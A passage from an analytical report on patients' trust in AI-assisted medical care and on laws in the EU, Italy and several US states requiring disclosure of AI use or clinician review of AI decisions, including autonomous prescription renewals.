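| How the doctor worked | Trust |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.17 |
| AI highlighted features while she looked at the images | 5.51 |
| AI highlighted features after she had assessed the images | 5.54 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis while she looked at the images | 4.87 |
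| AI suggested a diagnosis after she had assessed the images | 5.35 |

People trusted the doctor less only when the AI's diagnosis could influence her before she had formed her own. Many said a wrong suggestion might bias her, a reasonable fear given how often doctors in other experiments accepted wrong advice. The participants were mostly students in their twenties imagining an appointment, so older patients with eye disease might react differently. AI that highlighted features increased trust, so participants did not seem to dislike AI in general.

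### Accepting AI without a clinician

None of these experiments offered anyone a treatment that AI had chosen alone. In some of the earlier studies that Schaffernak and colleagues review, people accepted a doctor supported by AI as readily as a doctor working alone, but in others they did not. Some evidence suggests that people trust doctors working alone the most, doctors using AI less, and AI deciding by itself the least.

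People's use of AI at home suggests more willingness. According to the Pew Research Center, 51% of American adults use AI chatbots, and half of those users, or about a quarter of all adults, consult them about what is causing their symptoms. Among chatbot users, 29% ask for help deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider, a decision that no clinician checks.

These people chose to consult AI, knew what they were using and could ignore the answer. Someone whose clinic starts sending renewals to an AI system may have none of these advantages. The trial of autonomous eye screening in young people is closer to that situation. All 81 patients in the AI group completed the examination, but they or their families had already agreed to join a study, so the trial cannot show how many ordinary patients would refuse.

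### The fall in consent from 81.6% to 55.3%

*The Informed Consent Frontier*, a report from Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, cites a study as showing that consent fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, disclosed how it stored data. Opponents of disclosure could use this statistic, but the report later cites the same study for the opposite claim, that detailed disclosures make patients more likely to consent.

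*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) concerned software that records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the doctor's notes. The patients were deciding whether to let it record them, not whether to let AI diagnose or treat them.

The researchers surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients who said they had already encountered such software. Of these, 84 consented when given a brief description, and 57 consented when given a longer one that added details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. The survey combined questions about real visits with hypothetical scenarios, so these figures are not the hospital's actual consent rates.

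Because the longer description added several facts at once, nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds. Privacy may have been a factor, since 61 of the 103 patients did not want the software company to have their data, and 101 thought it important to know who could access the recordings. About half said they would censor themselves when discussing illegal activity.

The patients were more wary of AI that did clinical work. While 63% were comfortable with software that wrote routine notes, only 43% were comfortable with AI support for treatment plans and 30% for diagnosis. The fall in consent does not show how many would refuse such care, or how they would react to learning the AI's error rate.

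Actual refusals may be much rarer. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, on more than 2.5 million uses of similar software. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when staff followed a standard procedure for informing them, such as a sign or a spoken explanation.

Refusing is easy in a survey, so surveys may exaggerate how many people would refuse in a clinic. But refusing can be too hard in a clinic, where patients may not notice the sign or may not want to disappoint their doctor. One NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The Kaiser figure therefore shows that a health system can inform patients without many of them refusing, but not that 99.5% understood and agreed.

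### What a fall in trust would prove

A fall in trust after disclosure has at least two possible explanations. Patients may be reacting to the word "AI", which would make the fall a drawback of telling them. Or they may have learned something that matters to their decision, and the fall would then be evidence that the information was material.

The NYU result looks more like evidence that the omitted information was material to patients' decisions. At least 27 of the 84 patients who agreed after the brief description, or about a third, would not have agreed after the longer one, which explained where the recording went. The brief description produced a higher consent rate partly because it left this out, so a hospital has no good reason to try to preserve that rate.

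The reactions to the advertisements look more like a drawback of telling patients. Using AI for administration is weak evidence of whether a doctor is competent, yet people rated her lower for it. As Hatherley's example of the gay doctor shows, people can react strongly to a fact that has no bearing on the quality of their care. Still, some patients may reasonably have expected a more impersonal clinic.

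To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could check whether patients lose more trust when the AI is riskier. Suppose one clinic's AI misses 2 tumours in 100 and another's misses 20, and both clinics tell patients these figures. If trust falls equally at both, patients are probably reacting to AI in general. If it falls only at the second clinic, the notice has helped them trust the more accurate AI. The German experiment is an informal version of this test, because trust fell in the arrangement most likely to mislead the doctor.

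If telling patients about AI lowers their trust, that would not prove that clinics should keep quiet. In the experiments on medical advice, people trusted answers more when they wrongly believed a doctor alone had written them. A clinic that uses AI without telling patients benefits from the same mistake, but only until they find out. None of these experiments measured how patients react to finding out later, and that discovery could damage trust more than an early notice would.

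Lower ratings also would not prove that disclosure harms anyone's health. Disclosure would do harm if it led patients to turn down or abandon care that was good for them, but there is little evidence on whether it does. British participants were less willing to follow advice they thought came from AI. In the first German experiment, people trusted a doctor less when AI had suggested a diagnosis, but were not significantly less willing to follow her advice. To find out, researchers would have to follow real patients and record whether they took their tablets or came back for the next examination.

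If a clinic finds that patients lose trust, it may be able to change how it uses AI instead of hiding it. An eye doctor could assess the images and tell the patient what she thinks before looking at the AI's diagnosis. In the German experiment, that order raised trust from 4.87 to 5.35, slightly above the score for a doctor without AI. It might also make her better at noticing the AI's mistakes. A company whose AI renews prescriptions alone cannot do this, because no doctor has formed a view. It would have to earn patients' trust with evidence of how the AI performs and an easy way to reach a clinician. These experiments did not test whether that would be enough.

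## What the law requires

Some patients have a legal right to know when AI is involved in their care, but usually only if they talk to the AI or read something it wrote. Fewer laws deal with AI that decides on treatment by itself, and several of those forbid it instead of requiring that patients be told.

No single federal law broadly requires US health-care providers to disclose their use of AI, as the columnist Knutsson notes for Fox News, so the country's rules come mostly from the states. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) shows how quickly state laws have multiplied. The ones discussed here are among those that most directly require a notice or a clinician's review. These laws and the European rules are in force in December 2026 unless a later date is given.

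### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers AI systems that interact directly with people. The company that develops the system, not the clinic that uses it, must design it so that people are told they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction with it. This duty doesn't apply if a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. A clinician's review of the output doesn't remove the duty, because the duty arises from the system's interaction with the person.

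Article 50(1) covers a chatbot that asks about symptoms, but probably not autonomous eye screening, because a staff member takes the photographs and the patient doesn't interact directly with the software.

Two other articles come closer to a duty to tell patients about decisions. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when certain high-risk AI systems make, or help to make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person adversely affected by such a decision ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. Both apply only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

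*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that the Act also treats software as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, which in practice covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Being a medical device does not put a system on the Annex III list, so neither article applies to a program that reads mammograms or recommends cancer drugs. A patient could use both articles against an emergency triage system, but Article 26(11) does not apply until 2 December 2027.

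Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Developers must design their systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Hospitals must assign oversight to competent staff. The EU has postponed these requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Until then, only medical-device law determines whether such products can be sold.

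Even after 2028, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not require a clinician to approve each decision. When AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Its drafters therefore knew how to require prior review, but they did not require it for medicine. A hospital that monitored an autonomous system closely and could shut it down might comply.

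### Automated decisions under European and Italian law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older than the AI Act but more relevant to autonomous care. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but when the decision uses health data, they apply only if the person has given explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. The organisation must have safeguards in both cases.

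The GDPR also requires the organisation to tell the person, when it collects the data, that it makes automated decisions of this kind. The notice must give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

If a clinic in Spain let AI renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets without a doctor, it would probably need the patient's explicit consent, because the decision could affect the patient significantly. This leaves aside the rules on who may prescribe. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities give access to health services as an example of a significant effect, and a refused renewal could leave the patient without medicine. Both points would weaken any argument by the clinic that renewing an unchanged prescription has no significant effect.

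Article 22 may not apply when a doctor is involved in a decision, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Under the same guidelines, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023. A German credit agency calculated scores automatically, and lenders used them in deciding whom to lend to. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A patient could make the same argument about an AI risk score that doctors nearly always follow, but the case concerned loans, and a court might treat a doctor's judgement differently from a lender's.

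Italy has the broadest duty to inform patients. Article 7 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to know about the use of AI in their care. The right applies regardless of whether the patient talks to the AI, how risky the AI is, or whether a doctor has checked its output. But the article does not specify who must tell the patient, when, or in how much detail. Read literally, it covers software that sharpens an X-ray as well as software that recommends surgery, so hospitals may be tempted to put one sentence about AI on every admission form.

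### California and Texas

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 2025. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024), it covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. Each message must state that generative AI produced it and explain how to reach a person. The statement must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on display throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt.

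So is any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The law does not define those words.

AB 3030 also does not cover AI that influences a decision but doesn't write to the patient. According to LexBlog, the law applies to newly created content, not to predictions or recommendations about existing data. In Cohen's example, a surgeon recommends removing a man's prostate on an AI system's advice. Under AB 3030, she could explain the operation in her own words without mentioning the software.

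The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations for treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must also review every record created with AI, but reviewing the records does not excuse them from telling patients.

Texas requires only a review consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. A doctor could meet record-keeping standards without asking whether the AI's recommendation was right for her patient. A Texas Legislature analysis describes a duty to make sure that the data are accurate, but it covers an earlier version of the law. The enacted law also sets no deadline or wording for the disclosure, so a surgeon might tell her patient about the AI only after his operation.

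A second Texas law, HB 149, does set a deadline. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) requires a provider to give notice no later than the day the treatment or service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but it can be a link to another web page.

HB 149 is ambiguous about software that the patient never sees. It applies when AI "is used in relation to" care, which could include such software. But it requires telling the patient that he is interacting with an AI system, which would be untrue if only his radiologist used it. The law firm AGG takes the broad view in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, whose full title refers to the use of AI in health-care services generally. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements,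 Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering care in which the patient interacts with AI. The disagreement matters little for diagnosis, because S.B. 1188 requires disclosure anyway.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce HB 149, so patients cannot sue under it. A provider who corrects a violation within 60 days of a warning pays nothing. After that, penalties start at $10,000 for a violation that could have been corrected and $80,000 for one that could not.

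### Utah, Illinois and the Joint Commission

Utah's first AI disclosure law, in 2024, required licensed professionals to tell people when they were interacting with generative AI. It was unclear what counted as "interacting." In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Setting*, Hagen and Davies (2024) advised doctors, as a precaution, to tell patients aloud before using software that turns a conversation into notes.

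Utah narrowed its law in 2025. Section 13-77-103, in the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), now concerns AI designed to simulate human conversation, which note-taking software does not do. A licensed professional must prominently disclose the AI if the interaction is "high-risk", for example because it collects health data or gives personal medical advice that someone could rely on for an important decision. The professional must do this at the start of a spoken interaction or before a written one, but is safe from enforcement if the chatbot itself clearly discloses, at the start and throughout, that it is AI.

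Other businesses have a lighter duty and must disclose their use of AI only if a customer clearly asks whether he is dealing with it. McDermott's *How the Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act Impacts Health Professionals* (2024) described an odd result when the first version of the law passed. A company whose AI helps a patient decide whether he needs care can stay silent until he asks, but a doctor who uses AI for much the same purpose must tell him first.

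Illinois regulates AI in therapy more strictly. Its Public Act 104-0054 took effect in August 2025 and is reproduced in *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a compilation by BSRB, the Kansas regulator of behavioural health professions. A therapist who records or transcribes a session and uses AI to support her work must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and then get the client's consent.

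The Act requires agreement to be explicit, informed, voluntary and revocable. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI does not count, and neither does closing a pop-up window. Most companies that offer AI directly to patients would have to redesign their sign-up screens to meet that standard.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published non-binding guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* asks hospitals to notify patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and to seek consent where relevant. Unlike most of the state laws, it covers decisions as well as conversations, but it leaves each hospital to decide what is appropriate.

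### The notice laws side by side

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | When | What the patient must be told | Does a clinician's review remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with AI | Developer | By the first interaction | That it is AI, unless obvious | No |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated means | Organisation that controls the data | When it collects the data | That the decision is automated, the logic and the likely consequences | Yes, if the review is meaningful |
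| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Any use of AI in care | Not specified | Not specified | That AI is in use | No |
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a message about the patient's health | Health facility, clinic or doctor's office | At the start of a letter or email; throughout a chat or video; at the start and end of audio | That generative AI produced it, and how to reach a person | Yes |
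| Texas SB 1188 | AI used for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | Practitioner | Not specified | That the practitioner uses AI | No |
| Texas HB 149 | AI used in relation to care | Provider of the care | By the first day of care, or soon after in an emergency | That the patient is interacting with AI | No |
| Utah 13-77-103 | Conversation with AI that collects health data or gives personal medical advice | Licensed professional | At the start if spoken, beforehand if written | That the patient is interacting with generative AI | Possibly |
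| Illinois Public Act 104-0054 | AI supports therapy in a recorded or transcribed session | Therapist | Before using the AI | That the therapist will use AI, and why; the client must consent | No |

The answer for Utah is "possibly" because its definition of generative AI covers only systems that work with "limited or no human oversight". A clinic could argue that a doctor who approves each message provides more than limited oversight. That argument might work for emails that AI drafts overnight, but not for a live chatbot, because no doctor can approve every reply before the patient reads it.

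### When a clinician's review removes the notice

California's exemption has a reasonable purpose. A doctor who carefully reads, corrects and sends a draft has made the message her own, as she would if a nurse had drafted it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone check what AI writes. Without the exemption, patients would see the same warning on messages whether or not anyone had checked them, and might soon stop noticing it.

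This defence depends on careful review, which AB 3030 does not require. A clinician who opens forty drafts and clicks "send" on each after five seconds can say that she has read and reviewed them. The law does not require her to open the patient's record, know anything about his condition or be his doctor. Any provider licensed under the state's health-professions code can do the review, so on the wording alone an optometrist could approve a message about blood thinners, although the rules of her own profession might stop her.

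In a hypothetical clinic, AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients, and 20 of them contain a serious mistake. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians reached the right answer in 34% of the decisions where the AI was wrong. If the clinic's reviewers did as well, they would stop about 7 of the 20 mistakes and send the other 13 without mentioning AI. If a notice led one in five of those 13 patients to check with a pharmacist, it would expose 2 or 3 more mistakes. The exemption makes the clinic choose between a review and a notice when patients could have both.

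Having both means that about 980 other patients also see a line about AI. That is worthwhile for advice about medicines, but not for a message saying that a cholesterol test was normal. An exemption limited to low-risk messages would make more sense than one that covers every message a clinician has looked at.

Patients are told that AI wrote a message and how to reach a person only if nobody has checked the message. A cursory review can therefore leave a patient worse off than no review, because he loses that information and sees a clinician's name, which gives him more reason to trust the message.

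The GDPR handles this better because its test is whether the reviewer could really have changed the decision. That standard is harder to enforce, because a regulator cannot easily tell from a signature how much thought the reviewer gave the case. But a clinic could keep evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they opened the record and how many planted errors they catch. California could make its exemption depend on such evidence. Or it could drop the exemption and accept a one-line notice on reviewed messages, like the one suggested earlier for the ibuprofen reply. If the notice named the doctor who had checked the message, she would have a reason to make sure the notice was true.

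A more basic objection applies even to careful review. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that AI's part in a judgement can itself be material information. Radiology software sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans and marks the areas that look suspicious, so it has influenced her conclusion before she reviews anything. Like Cohen, the note draws on court cases about substitute surgeons, and it adds cases in which a trainee took part or a hospital sent a scan elsewhere for reading.

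The note proposes that doctors should acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Patients would not gain a right to a technical explanation or to care without AI. It can be hard to tell when AI has become a meaningful participant, since a radiologist who sees the software's marks first may not know whether they affected her judgment. Texas avoids this problem by requiring disclosure whenever a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, but this means telling some patients about software that made no difference.

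### Which laws cover autonomous treatment

Most of these laws would not require anyone to tell the man with the blood-pressure tablets that no doctor considered his prescription before AI renewed it, which is what he most needs to know. At most, he would typically get a notice that he is talking to AI.

The duties in American notice laws also tend to depend on a licensed person providing the service. Utah's stricter duty applies to individuals who provide services in a licensed occupation. Texas's S.B. 1188 applies to practitioners who use AI, and HB 149 defines health-care services as those that a licensed individual provides. A company whose AI treats patients with no clinician involved could argue that none of these duties applies to it. A court might reject that argument, particularly in Texas, where HB 149 also mentions "treatment" without defining it. Still, it is strange that patients'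 right to a notice becomes less certain as the clinician's role shrinks.

Doctronic's patients get a notice because the company's agreement with Utah requires one. A company that wanted to offer the same service without joining the state's trials would first have to deal with the rules on who may prescribe.

Utah's H.B. 452 (2025) requires companies that supply mental health chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI, whether or not a licensed therapist is involved. The chatbot must state this before the user can start, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Legislators could extend this duty to suppliers of AI that prescribes or diagnoses, and also require the AI to state whether a clinician will approve its decision.

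Several places restrict autonomous care directly. The Illinois Act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI may propose a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Companies cannot offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. These bans apply even if the client consents, and a therapist cannot make an AI's therapeutic conversation legal by reading the transcript later. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on therapists' use of AI do not apply to psychiatrists. Nevada also forbids AI to provide mental or behavioural health care, with fines of up to $15,000.

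Article 7 of the Italian law requires that patients be informed about the use of AI in their care. It also treats AI in health care as support and reserves the decision for medical professionals in every case. This seems to rule out all fully autonomous care, even when patients want it and trials have shown it to be safe.

California's AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, will impose a similar rule from 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), it forbids health-care providers to use AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Where AI only advises, clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, and Sheppard's *California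 Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) adds that licensing boards can seek a court order against unlicensed practice.

AB 1979 would probably stop a California clinic from copying the later phases of Utah's trial, because in those phases AI renews prescriptions before any doctor sees them. Its effect on other autonomous systems is harder to predict. An insulin app that adjusts a patient's dose may be lawful, since patients are already allowed to adjust their own insulin under a doctor's plan. The position of autonomous eye screening, such as IDx-DR, is less clear. Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* lists exemptions for trainees and for automated messages and documentation that involve no professional judgement, but none for devices that the FDA has authorised to work without a clinician. Clinics may have to have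 someone check IDx-DR's results if reading a retinal photograph is a function reserved for licensed professionals, but they can continue using it alone if the reading is a test, like a blood analyser's potassium measurement.

The word "independently" also raises the problem of cursory review again, because a clinic could add a doctor who approves every renewal in a few seconds and say that the AI no longer acts by itself. Regulators could object that this breaches the duty to preserve independent judgement, since a doctor who has no time to disagree isn't exercising independent judgement. The duty's effect will depend on whether the medical board examines clinics' workloads or only checks that a doctor signed.

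Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have stopped employers from punishing health workers for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. According to Holland & Knight, he objected to the bill's standard of proof and doubted that the state's labour commissioner had the expertise to judge medical care. California will require clinicians to exercise independent judgement, but without the bill's protection against being punished for it.

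Newsom also vetoed SB 903, which would have banned AI from conducting psychotherapy unless the FDA had cleared it. He thought the bill was so broad that it would harm legitimate clinical tools. Its exception for FDA-cleared AI would have let companies earn permission with evidence, which neither the Illinois Act nor AB 1979 allows.

The GDPR is the only law in the table that gives patients a say in whether a machine decides for them. It allows a significant automated decision based on health data if the patient explicitly consents, and they can still ask for a person to intervene. It does not require the clinic to give an error rate or list what the AI cannot see. An American legislature that wanted to permit autonomous renewals could require consent, as the GDPR does, use the Illinois definition of consent so that a click on general terms would not count, and require the company to tell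 patients when, if ever, a doctor will look at the decision.
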